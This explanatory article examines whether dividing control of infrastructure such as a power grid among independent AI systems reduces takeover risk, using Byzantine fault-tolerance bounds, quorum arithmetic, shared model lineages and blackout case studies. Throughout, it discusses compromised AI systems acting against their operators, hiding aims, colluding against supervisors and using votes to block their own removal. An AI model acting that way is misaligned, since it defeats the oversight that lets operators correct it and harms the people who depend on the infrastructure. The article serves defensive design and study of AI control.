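# Does splitting control across many independent AI systems reduce takeover risk?

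## What does it mean to split control among separate AI systems?

Splitting control is a proposed safeguard against an AI takeover. The people responsible for a power grid, a communications network or an army would divide authority over it among several AI systems, which different organisations build and run, so that no single system could seize control of all of it. Engineers have long used the same idea to guard against equipment failure, and constitution writers have used it to guard against ambitious rulers. With AI, the idea assumes that the systems are separate in the ways that matter for preventing a takeover, which is hard to check.

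### Takeover

A takeover happens when an AI system, a group of AI systems, or a few people using them gain control that the legitimate operators can no longer take back. An AI system that blacked out a city for an afternoon would do great damage, but this would be a takeover only if it also locked the engineers out of the controls for good, so that they could not disconnect it and restart the grid by hand.

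The definition covers two different fears. One is that AI systems will act on aims of their own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes the extreme case in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. In that case, AI systems rather than humans determine what happens in the world. He thinks systems about as capable as people could gain this control if there were enough of them, once businesses had deployed them throughout the economy. It would not require a single overwhelmingly intelligent machine. Having many AI systems is therefore part of the danger as well as part of the proposed remedy.

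The other fear is that a small group or even one person could use such systems to seize a state, as argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Today even dictators need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. AI systems that replaced them and obeyed one leader would remove that check. Both fears could also come true, because a coup leader might win with the help of AI systems that hide their own aims, and then lose power to them.

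From here on, a compromised system means any AI system that acts against its operators, whether because of its own aims, a hidden flaw, sabotage or an outside attacker. The cause often makes little difference to how a safeguard should be designed.

### What there is to control

Controlling infrastructure involves several kinds of decisions. On an electricity grid, for example, supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so someone sets dispatch, meaning which power stations run and at what output. Operating the grid also involves opening and closing lines, keeping the voltage within limits, and shedding load when supply falls short, which means deliberately cutting off some customers so that the rest of the grid survives. Slower decisions include which lines to take out of service for repair and who may log in to these controls.

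In North America, several control rooms share the work of running the power grid. *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a voluntary guideline from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), lists duties for four kinds of operator. A reliability coordinator watches a wide area, coordinates the next day's dispatch plan and can direct others to shed load (cut power to some customers). A balancing authority matches generation to demand, a transmission operator looks after lines and voltage, and a generator operator runs its plant to an agreed schedule.

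This division distributes work but does not defend against a traitor. Generator operators adjust their units to the needs or direction of the balancing authority or the transmission operator, and the guideline is meant to give everyone the same picture of the grid. Operators lower in that chain would probably obey a false instruction from above.

Whoever grants permissions can change what each system controls, for example by allowing a system that only reads data to open circuit breakers. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design that gives AI agents read-only access by default and ties each of their actions to the identity and permissions of a particular human.

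Official guidance is cautious about letting AI control industrial equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued in December 2025 with partners in six other countries, places simple predictive models close to the equipment and large language models in the business offices. It says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

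Researchers are building systems that go further. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) surveys several, including Grid-Agent, in which one AI agent plans how to bring a grid back within its operating limits and another validates the plan. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes AI agents that help transmission operators test whether a network can withstand expected conditions, with human checkpoints. A grid run by AI systems is still a projection, though not a remote one, because *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) already describes AI as essential, or nearly so, to managing the energy grid.

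### Seven systems, one grid

Suppose a regional grid some years from now relies on seven AI systems, supervised by human engineers who seldom step in. The grid's owners can divide control among the seven by partition, voting or separation of roles.

Under partition, each system alone controls a different part of running the grid. One sets dispatch, one switches lines, one manages voltage, one sheds load, one orders repairs, one handles power exchanges with neighbouring regions, and one grants access. If the dispatch system is compromised, it can run the wrong power stations and leave the region short of electricity, and nothing within dispatch will stop it. But it cannot open a line or change a password, so the engineers still have six working systems they can use to isolate it and recover.

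Partition limits how far a compromised system reaches but not the harm it can do within that reach, and some systems can do far more harm than others. A compromised load-shedding system could black out the entire region on its own. A compromised access system is worse still, since it could end the partition by granting itself the permissions of the other six. If the system that runs the generators carries out whatever the dispatch system sends, an attacker who controls dispatch also controls the generators, so the two are effectively one part even if they are nominally separate.

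With voting, by contrast, all seven systems judge the same proposed action, such as opening a major line, and the grid carries it out only if a minimum number of them, the quorum, agree. With a quorum of five, one compromised system can do very little with its vote alone. To get a harmful action approved, it needs four of the six sound systems to vote yes, and they have no reason to do so unless something has misled them. It also can't block a necessary action by voting no, because the other six systems can still supply the five votes required.

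If the owners require unanimity, a harmful action needs the approval of all seven systems, but any one system can block every action, including shedding load in an emergency, and the grid may collapse as a result. If they set the quorum at four, the grid can still act when up to three systems are silent or obstructive, but a harmful action needs only four votes.

A vote also protects the breakers only if they refuse any command that lacks five approvals. If one of the seven systems, or the software that counts the votes, has its own credentials for the breakers, it can ignore the result. Voting moves trust from the seven systems to the vote-counting software and the breakers, which is an improvement only because those can be much simpler and easier to inspect.

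The remaining arrangement is separation of roles, in which one system proposes or acts and others check, approve or veto. On the example grid, one system might draft a switching plan, a second test it against a model of the grid, and a third compare it with the operating rules. A fourth might issue a permission valid only for that plan, and a fifth carry it out, while the last two watch the meters and audit the logs. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives the reasoning behind such designs: a language model can make things up or drift from its objective, and no component should be able to turn such an error into an action by itself.

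A compromised planner can propose harmful plans, time them badly, or overwhelm the checkers with proposals, but it cannot execute any of them. A compromised checker can approve a bad plan or block a good one, but it cannot write the bad plan itself. The system that carries out plans is the dangerous one because it operates the equipment, and the arrangement contains it only if the equipment rejects commands that lack a matching permission.

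Seven roles can offer less protection than they appear to, because the checkers look for different things and so don't back one another up as seven voters would. If only the rules checker would notice that a plan cuts off a hospital, a compromised planner and a compromised rules checker are enough to get that plan through, however well the other five systems work.

The checkers also need sound information. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) argues that in power grids, when the agent that proposes an action and the gate that approves it rely on the same corrupt evidence, their agreement gives no independent assurance. Voters that all read the same sensors have the same weakness.

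Real arrangements would presumably mix the three. An operator could partition routine work by district, require a vote for the few actions that could bring down the region, and have a separate role grant access. But all three assume that when one system is compromised, most of the others are not.

### Separate in what sense?

Whether that assumption holds depends on what "separate" means, and people use the word in at least four ways. The table applies each meaning to the seven systems on the grid.

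| The seven systems have separate... | What differs between them | What can still compromise all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | The running program and its task | A flaw in the one model, its developer, or the company that runs it |
| Operators | Staff, passwords and servers | A flaw in the one model, or its developer |
| Developers | Companies, engineers and training runs | A flaw from a common ancestor or common training data |
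| Lineages | Weights, teacher models and decisive training data | False evidence, weak software around the models, or deliberate cooperation |

The easiest way to split control is to use separate copies of one model. A software team can assign planning, execution and verification to different agents that run on the same model with different instructions. This helps because no single conversation or task has all the permissions, and one copy may well catch another's mistake. But any hidden flaw in the model is in every copy, so an input that triggers it in the planner may also trigger it in the checker.

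Having separate operators limits the damage from a security breach. If seven utilities each run the model on their own servers, a thief who steals one utility's passwords gets access to only one system, although all seven still run the same model.

AI systems from separate developers may not be independent of each other. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and a company can start from weights that another company has published. It can also use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of somebody else's model, called the teacher. Two products with different names and owners may therefore descend from one model. A lineage is a group of AI systems that share enough of their origin (weights, teacher model or decisive training data) to share a flaw, which could be an innocent mistake or a secret loyalty that someone planted.

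Forethought describes a version of this problem for autonomous weapons. A government might buy them from several manufacturers so that no one manufacturer could subvert enough of them to stage a coup. But if those manufacturers all designed their weapons with AI from a single project, that project could still subvert every weapon the government bought. Forethought therefore wants different AI projects, as well as different manufacturers, to supply the systems that design and pilot the weapons.

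Splitting control works as a safeguard only if the AI systems were developed separately. A buyer who asks for seven systems may well get seven copies of one system, partly because copies cost less and partly because the buyer can't tell the difference from the outside.

### Who proposes it

Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. It reasons that if a government relied on a single supplier whose systems had hidden loyalties or a common security hole, every system the government and the army relied on would have the same problem. Several projects of similar ability could instead supply AI systems that monitor each other wherever the stakes are high.

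Projects can monitor each other only if none gets far ahead of the rest. Forethought concedes that a single centralised project might ease the race between companies and keep its models more secure, so the case against centralising is one consideration among several. Buying AI systems from many suppliers also doesn't help if they all obey the same leader, so Forethought separately recommends that no one person should command enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

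Karnofsky describes a similar idea for AI systems with their own aims. He lists "AI checks and balances" as one of three main hopes for keeping such systems safe. He compares the problem to that of an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot judge the candidates, but might get them to evaluate and criticise one another. Similarly, some AI systems could criticise the plans of others, audit their behaviour at random, or find and patch the security holes that a hostile system would exploit.

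Karnofsky's longer treatment, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), adds an argument for using AI in this role. An AI watchdog may "think like" the system it supervises, and so may spot chances for deception that no human would see. This advantage conflicts with the need for separate lineages, because a watchdog similar enough to the system to anticipate it may also share its blind spots. Karnofsky is also describing what one imaginary AI company, Magma, could do with its own models. He wants Magma to vary their abilities and incentives, which could produce useful differences but is much less than Forethought asks for.

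Karnofsky worries that humans might be unable to referee when one AI system accuses another of deception. The systems might also coordinate against their supervisors, and he considers it a major open question how likely that is to defeat the whole approach. Or checks that worked at first might fail as the systems became more capable. *Response to Holden's alignment plan* is more pessimistic. It argues that Karnofsky's tools are too similar to those people have already tried in building human institutions, few of which have reduced existential risk. That seems a fair reason not to assume that checks and balances will work just because they are familiar, but it does not show that they fail. Divided governments and armies have a long enough record to test the comparison with human institutions.

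Regardless of that record, the main objection to splitting control is that systems that look separate may share a flaw and fail together, and that even truly separate systems may collude.

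## How many compromised systems can such an arrangement survive?

Around 1980, computer scientists worked out how many unreliable machines a voting group can tolerate. If the voters can only send one another messages, surviving f compromised systems takes at least 3f + 1 systems in total, so seven can survive two. If a trusted device counts the votes, 2f + 1 are enough, so seven can survive three. These limits hold however cleverly the compromised systems cooperate. But every system compromised through a shared flaw counts towards f, so a single flaw may be enough to defeat a group of seven systems descended from the same model.

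### Three parties and one liar

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, studied processors that exchange messages in pairs. Each holds a private value, such as a clock time or a sensor reading. The sound processors must all end up with the same list of everyone's values, and the list must give the true value for every sound processor. This is difficult because a faulty processor may send conflicting values to different partners. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a component may do anything. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one of them being faulty.

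The name comes from a story the same three researchers told two years later. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagine a commander who sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three men is a traitor. The commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. The second lieutenant may be lying, in which case the first must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it, or the commander may have given two different orders. The first lieutenant cannot tell these cases apart, so he has to obey whatever order he receives directly. The second lieutenant is in the same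 position. A treacherous commander can therefore make one attack and the other retreat. Further rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep sending messages that fit both explanations.

A similar failure could happen in a power grid where two lines feed a city and a different AI system controls each line. A compromised coordinator could tell the first system that only line 1 is going out for repair, and tell the second that only line 2 is. Both uncompromised systems would follow a reasonable instruction, and together they would cut off the city's power.

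Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to larger groups by letting each of the three generals stand in for several others. Suppose a method let six systems survive two traitors. Three generals could use it by each simulating two of the six. One treacherous general would then account for two treacherous systems, which the method can survive, so three generals could survive one traitor. Since they cannot, no such method exists. The same reasoning shows that no group of three or more can survive f traitors if it has 3f or fewer members.

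Four generals can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three reports he now has. If the commander is loyal, two true reports outweigh one lie. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision. If there is no majority, they all retreat. With seven systems and two traitors, the procedure adds another round of relaying, for three rounds in total. The last round alone takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages, which is a small load for computers but does take time.

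### Why five votes out of seven

Voting on actions gives the same bound with a shorter argument. Let n be the number of systems and q the quorum. The compromised systems may stay silent, so the sound ones must be able to reach the quorum alone, which means q can be at most n − f. Two conflicting actions must also never both reach the quorum. Any two groups of q systems share at least 2q − n members. If they share at least f + 1, at least one of those members is sound and won't vote for both actions.

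Substituting the largest permitted quorum, n − f, into the second condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1. When n is 3f + 1, the quorum is 2f + 1, and two quorums share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members. Pease and colleagues already used this overlap in their proof. In the example grid, f is two and the quorum is five, so two quorums share at least three systems, of which at most two are compromised. With only six systems, the quorum would have to be four, and two quorums could share only two members, both compromised.

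If an action needs approval from q of n systems, it takes q compromised systems to force it without help and n − q + 1 to block it, since that leaves fewer than q others. If there is no common record of the votes, compromised systems can also get two conflicting actions approved by telling some uncompromised systems that they support one action and telling the rest that they support the other, which takes 2q − n compromised systems.

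| Quorum out of seven | Compromised systems needed to force an action | Needed to block an action | Needed to get two conflicting actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Five is the only quorum in the table at which two compromised systems can do none of these things.

Blocking actions can lead to a takeover, just as forcing them can. Forcing is the more obvious route, so owners might prefer a higher quorum even though it allows more blocking. But if the seven systems vote on whether to revoke a system's credentials, three compromised ones can block their own removal, and the operators can't take back control through the vote. Human engineers would therefore need a way to disconnect a system without a vote.

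Owners also have to decide what happens when no quorum forms. Lamport and colleagues have their generals retreat by default if no order arrives. A power grid has no single default that suits every situation. Leaving everything as it is may be fine on a quiet afternoon but disastrous when demand exceeds supply.

### Signatures, vote counters and slow networks

The three-general argument works only because a traitor can misreport what somebody else said. If every order carries a signature that no one can forge, the second lieutenant can show the first a "retreat" order signed by the commander, and both then know that the commander is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues show that, with signatures, all loyal lieutenants can agree on a single sender's order however many traitors there are. A vote also needs a loyal majority, because a majority of traitors could decide the outcome, so voting with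 signatures takes 2f + 1 systems to tolerate f traitors.

Signatures only help if someone trustworthy sets up the keys. Beerliová-Trubíniová, Hirt and Riser note in *Efficient Byzantine Agreement with Faulty Minority* that without any trusted setup, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. On the example grid, it would be convenient to have the AI system that grants access issue the keys, but it would be a terrible choice because, if compromised, it could sign on behalf of all seven.

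A trusted vote counter prevents the splitting attack. Each system sends one vote to one device, which keeps a single record, so a compromised system can't report different votes to different recipients. If f of the n systems are compromised, the quorum must be more than f so that they can't force an action, and at most n − f so that they can't block one. Both conditions can be met only if n ≥ 2f + 1. Seven systems with a quorum of four can therefore survive three being compromised, provided the device is sound and the equipment obeys only that device.

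A weaker mechanism than a central counter can reach the same threshold. Liu-Zhang, Maram and Maurer cite a result for networks in which any b parties can hold a conversation where everyone hears the same thing. Consistent messages are possible if and only if the faulty share of parties is below (b − 1)/(b + 1). This limit is one third for ordinary two-party messages and one half for three-way conversations, so making a liar address two listeners at once is enough to match the central counter.

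These methods also need a limit on how long messages can take. Lamport and colleagues detect a missing message by waiting a fixed time, which requires a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree. Without a limit, a compromised system that stays silent looks the same as an uncompromised one with a slow connection. Abraham, Dolev and Stern (2020) restate the classic result of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson for networks with unlimited delays: any method that survives even one crashed participant must have a possible run that never finishes, although the probability of this happening may be zero.

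If messages can be delayed without limit, signatures also no longer reduce the number of systems needed. Of n systems, f may be compromised and never answer, so the others must act after hearing from n − f. But the f that haven't answered may be uncompromised and merely slow, while f of those that have answered are compromised. For uncompromised answers to outnumber compromised ones, n − 2f must exceed f, so n must again be at least 3f + 1. If a design relies on signatures and has no trusted counter, an attacker who can slow the network may therefore reduce the number of compromised systems that a group of seven can survive from three to two.

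### Counting lineages

All of these bounds treat the systems as interchangeable, so that any f of them might be compromised. This misdescribes the danger from AI systems, because a flaw in one model is likely to affect related models but not others. Hirt and Maurer (2000), in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, replace the number f with a list of groups that an adversary could corrupt together. The adversary corrupts one group on the list, and the other parties don't know which. The parties can compute jointly and securely if and only if no three groups on the list together include everyone. Liu-Zhang and colleagues give the same condition for sending consistent messages.

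If three groups on the list together include every system, the problem reduces to that of the three generals. Each group can act as one general, and the sound systems can't work out which of the three is lying. The old bound is the special case in which the list contains every possible group of f systems, since three such groups can include every system when n is 3f or less.

With a trusted counter, the condition weakens to requiring that no two listed groups together include every system. The counter can approve an action if all the systems that have not voted for it could belong to a single listed group. A compromised group then cannot block an action that every other system votes for. It could force an action by itself only if all the other systems belonged to another listed group, which the condition rules out. Cramer, Damgård and Maurer (1997), in *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party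 Computation*, reach the same condition for joint computation protected by cryptography.

Suppose the seven systems on the grid come from three lineages, of three, two and two systems. Those three groups cover all seven systems, so the arrangement fails the test. If the lineage of three is bad, three systems are compromised, and the grid can survive only two. If the systems instead come from four lineages, of two, two, two and one, any three lineages leave out at least one system, so the arrangement passes. Surviving one bad lineage therefore takes four lineages, or three with a trusted counter. Surviving two takes seven, or five with a counter. Adding more systems from the same lineages makes no difference, so three hundred systems from three lineages would still fail the test.

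The voting rule also has to count lineages instead of systems. Suppose one lineage supplies four of the seven systems and three others supply one each. This arrangement passes the test, because any three lineages still leave out the fourth. But giving each system one vote would fail, because the lineage of four could force any action if four votes were required and block every action if five were. The owners would have to give each lineage one vote and require three of the four.

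The list should also include groups other than lineages, such as systems that share a data centre. Suppose that in the arrangement that passed, with lineages of two, two, two and one, a single data centre hosts the third pair and the remaining system. An intruder there would control three systems. The first pair, the second pair and the data centre would then cover all seven, so the arrangement fails. With a trusted counter it would still pass, because no two groups cover more than five. Any such test is reliable only if the list is complete, and a buyer who doesn't know that two vendors trained on the outputs of the same model will leave that group off.

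He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, count the smallest number of underlying faults that could reach enough voters to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve and three of them read the same out-of-date measurements, that number is one. They prove that it can be one for a quorum of any size, and that discovering a shared source can never raise it. Adding voters while the quorum stays the same can't raise it either, since every group that could approve an action before still can.

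At a quorum of five, the grid with lineages of three, two and two scores two, and the grid with two, two, two and one scores three. The score covers only forcing an action, so it doesn't reflect that the largest lineage in the first grid can block every action by itself. He and Yu tested their mechanism in simulations where they had programmed how faults spread, so their results don't show how often real models share faults.

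### Would this make AI systems safe?

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose applying these methods to AI directly. Instead of trying to make one model trustworthy, they would run 3f + 1 AI modules on the same input and act only when a quorum agrees. The modules would run in isolation and influence one another only through the vote. They would ideally differ in design, training data, hardware and vendor. As a precedent they cite the Space Shuttle, which ran four synchronised flight computers with the same software and kept a fifth, with independently written software, as a backup. They describe a design and how it might work in cars, chatbots and drone swarms, but report no experiment.

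The number of votes required is easy to get wrong. In one example from deVadoss and Artzt, one of five modules may be faulty, and the system acts after "at least 3 (or 4)" approve. Unless a trusted device counts the votes, three is too few, because two groups of three may share only one module, and that module may be the faulty one. If f is the number of faulty voters the system must tolerate, a quorum of 2f + 1 is right for exactly 3f + 1 voters, and it has to rise if there are more.

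A harder problem is that voting requires matching answers. Majority voting, as Lamport and colleagues describe it, assumes that sound processors given the same input produce the same output. Language models don't behave like that. Two sound models asked to relieve an overloaded line may draw up different switching plans, both acceptable, and a vote-counting program would count them as a disagreement. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing answers to a small set of commands, or letting one module propose an answer for the others to approve.

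Voting on a single proposal solves the matching problem but gives the proposer considerable power. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that a majority may accept a leader's mediocre answer even when other agents have better ones, and that several malicious leaders in succession can cause long delays. In their alternative, separate evaluator agents score every answer, and the system combines the scores with a geometric median, a kind of average that a minority of extreme scores can't shift far. This method still requires a majority of the evaluators to be honest.

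Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. deVadoss and Artzt describe a self-driving car in which four modules identify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag, while a fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on, and they present this as the system working, because in their example the fifth module is wrong. If the fifth were right, the same vote would send the car into a pedestrian. They do acknowledge that modules with a shared bias or a flawed objective "could consistently agree on a bad decision".

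The original theory didn't claim to solve this. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but they declined to define "bad". They reasoned that a few traitors can swing a majority only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option could be called bad. That may be reasonable for generals with equally good judgment, but it is much less reassuring when half the uncompromised AI systems have misread the situation.

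He and Yu (2026) formalize this gap in *The Honest Quorum Problem*. A voter may follow every rule of the protocol and still approve something it should have rejected, so He and Yu add two allowances to the usual bound. One covers rule-following voters that wrongly approve the same harmful action, and the other covers those whose support is missing when a good action needs it. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) draws a similar distinction between faulty and adversarial agents.

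The example grid has little room for error. With seven systems, a quorum of five and two compromised, a harmful action passes if three of the five sound systems are misled. A good action needs the approval of all five, so the compromised pair can block it if even one sound system times out or misjudges the plan. If the owners plan for only one compromised system, a good action can still pass when one sound system doesn't answer.

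The deepest difficulty is that f is an assumption. Buying seven systems protects an owner against two bad ones, but it is no evidence that at most two are bad. deVadoss and Artzt concede that a single design flaw affecting more than f modules voids the guarantee. The proofs allow the f faulty systems to coordinate perfectly, so deVadoss and Artzt aren't quite right to attribute this limit to the theory assuming independent faults. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the same explanation when it argues that models from one family can fail identically. The assumption of independence comes in earlier, when somebody argues from each model's individual record that no more than f will go bad together. Whether that argument is sound depends on how AI models fail, which the theory doesn't address.

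*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as "incorrect but not adversarial" in order to use 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1. This assumption may be sensible for catching slips in office work, but it is no use against a takeover, where the danger is a system that works against its operators. Owners can still use 2f + 1 systems to guard against a takeover, but only if they add a trusted counter.

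### What happens when language models try to agree

The theorems guarantee that a suitable procedure exists, but not that AI agents will find it by talking. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents the very easy task of agreeing on a number between 0 and 50, with no agent caring which. The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Of 600 runs with no malicious agents, only 41.6% ended with everyone on a number that one of them had started with. The success rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

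Merely warning the agents that some of them might be malicious, when none were, lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. The researchers then added between one and four real saboteurs to eight honest agents. Agreement became rarer still, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They seldom settled on a corrupted value, so the saboteurs could block a decision but could hardly force one. The saboteurs had to send everyone the same message, so the experiment did not test the attack that defeats three generals, in which a traitor sends the others conflicting messages.

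Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found a simple remedy in a similar game. They used fifteen honest agents running on a small Llama model, plus varying numbers of malicious ones. By the 3f + 1 bound, agreement is achievable with up to seven malicious agents. Without help, the agents often failed to agree when two were malicious and never agreed in the runs with six. The researchers then added a filter from the older literature, which removes the f highest and f lowest proposals before each honest agent sees them. Agreement rose to about 100%. It stayed there when they set the filter for six malicious agents but the true number was zero, two or four, which is encouraging for owners who know only an upper limit.

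The test was easy for the filter, though, because the malicious agents didn't know about it and pushed towards the ends of the range, where it cuts. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer adversary could propose values inside the honest range. The method also needs answers that can be put in order, which switching plans can't be. It seems that ordinary code should still do the counting for such plans, instead of the models deciding among themselves when they have agreed.

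*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems kept consensus with up to six malicious members, 85.7% of the group. This is far beyond the limit of one third, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers values that the listeners can't check. An agent that can solve the problem itself doesn't have to rely on the others' answers. Grid decisions can probably be checked in part, since a sound system can run a proposed plan through a model of the network, so sound systems may be harder to fool than the limit suggests. Checking plans doesn't protect the breakers, though, because six compromised systems out of seven have more than the five votes needed to operate them, whatever the seventh concludes.

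## How much of an infrastructure must an attacker hold to control it?

Under the voting bounds, a small enough minority of compromised systems is harmless, because a few votes can't operate any equipment. But if control is partitioned, an AI system that runs a tenth of a grid can misuse that tenth without anyone's agreement, and electricity flows between its part and the others. How much an attacker can achieve with a small share depends on whether the damage spreads and whether people can still restore service.

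### Ten systems with a tenth each

Suppose ten AI systems each run a tenth of a grid, and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that none is compromised is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 40%. That is about eight times the 5% risk of a single system running the whole grid.

Splitting control also makes each compromise smaller. The attacker holds 5% of the grid on average either way, but with a single system, this means a 5% chance of holding all of it. With ten systems, the attacker has about a 9% chance of holding more than one tenth of the grid, about a 1% chance of holding three tenths or more, and about a one-in-ten-trillion chance of holding all of it.

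These figures include only what the attacker holds directly. Let s be the chance that a compromised system can bring down the whole grid from the tenth it controls. Each of the ten systems then causes a total failure with probability 0.05 × s, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.05s)^10.

| Chance that damage spreads from a compromised tenth to the whole grid | Chance of total failure with ten systems | With one system |
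|---|---|---|
| 0% | Practically 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 50% | 22% | 5% |
| 100% | 40% | 5% |

The two arrangements carry the same risk of total failure when s is about 10%. Above that, dividing the grid makes total failure more likely. The break-even value of s is roughly one divided by the number of systems, so dividing a grid among a hundred systems reduces the risk only if s is below about 1%. A system that controls a smaller part of the grid should do less damage, but s won't necessarily fall as fast as the number of systems rises.

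The 5% is only an illustration, and the real figure may be rising. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports tests by the security company Frenos in which some AI models produced complete plans for attacking industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts. Other models did far worse, and Frenos tested planning, not execution.

### When a loss stays local and when it spreads

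Grid operators already plan for sudden losses under the N-1 rule. As the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explained in 2004 in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout*, the rule requires operators to run the grid so that it would stay within safe limits after losing its most important generator or transmission facility. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. They run a few areas to withstand two losses at once, for example where two lines share a structure that a single lightning strike could hit.

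Engineers designed the N-1 rule for equipment that breaks. An AI system in charge of a tenth of a grid might control dozens of generators and lines, and if compromised it could misuse them all at once. Equipment that keeps running on harmful instructions can also do more damage than equipment that stops. To extend N-1 to AI systems, operators would have to plan for the loss or misuse of everything that any one system controls.

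Grids can sometimes absorb losses much larger than a single generator. On 1 September 2026, an attack near a substation outside Cologne knocked offline five generating units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts. The grid operator Amprion said customers' supply was unaffected, according to The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026). Three of the five units were producing again within days, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Vollbetrieb erst kommende Woche nach Angriff auf Umspannwerk in Bergheim* (2026).

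In Spain, a smaller initial loss led to a total blackout. The official inquiry's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators (ENTSO-E), lists three groups of disconnections in the south and west of the country on 28 April 2025. They removed 355, 727 and 928 MW within 20 seconds, a total of about 2,000 MW and less than half of the loss near Cologne. Twelve seconds later, all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. Yet the operators' calculations had shown the system to be N-1 secure that morning, according to a digest of the inquiry in the trade publication Digital Substation.

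The Spanish failure was a cascade, in which each loss makes the next more likely. Voltage was already rising, and generators disconnected to protect themselves. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Automatic load shedding, a safeguard designed for a different kind of failure, started in both countries but could not stop the collapse because, according to ENTSO-E, the problem was excess voltage.

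The North American blackout of 2003 spread from the territory of one utility, FirstEnergy, in northern Ohio. FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines began to fail at 15:05, and for the next hour someone could still have averted the cascade. After 16:05:57, the blackout spread across much of the north-eastern United States and into Canada in about seven minutes. More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down, affecting an area with about 50 million people.

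Much of the equipment that spread the failure was working as intended. Protective relays disconnect a line when their measurements indicate a fault, and that afternoon the readings from overloaded lines looked like faults. The Task Force found that these relays had operated according to their settings and called them "the common mode of failure" that accelerated the spread. If the lines had stayed connected for another 15 minutes to an hour, operators or automatic systems might have limited the damage.

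If ten AI systems split control of a power grid, an attacker who holds one may not need to corrupt the other nine. Those nine could each disconnect equipment to protect their own part of the grid, and together bring down the whole. Voting theory correctly counts them as defenders, but their good behaviour doesn't stop a cascade of failures unless somebody has coordinated their responses in advance.

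In The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026), Martin Braun, who directs the German energy research institute Fraunhofer IEE, says there is no fixed share of lost capacity beyond which a grid collapses. He says it matters more which elements fail, whether they fail together, and how the grid is running at the time. He thinks physical attacks could plausibly cause long regional outages, but a nationwide blackout would be considerably harder to cause.

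Both blackouts stopped at physical boundaries. In 2003 the north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid and then broke into islands, areas cut off from their neighbours that have to balance their own supply and demand. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces had enough generation to stay lit, but other islands had too little and went dark. The separate grids serving most of Texas and the western third of the United States, which are connected to the eastern grid only by a few small direct-current links, were not affected. In 2025 the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnected during the collapse, and the rest of Europe saw no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

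So a partition contains damage best when each AI system runs an area that can keep operating when cut off from the rest. The example grid with seven systems does not meet this condition, because its owners divided it by function. Dispatch, voltage control and load shedding each cover the whole region, so engineers cannot isolate a compromised dispatch system by opening a power line. They could isolate a compromised system if the grid were divided by district, but only if each district had enough generation of its own and automatic load shedding to keep demand within that supply.

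### Disruption and lasting control

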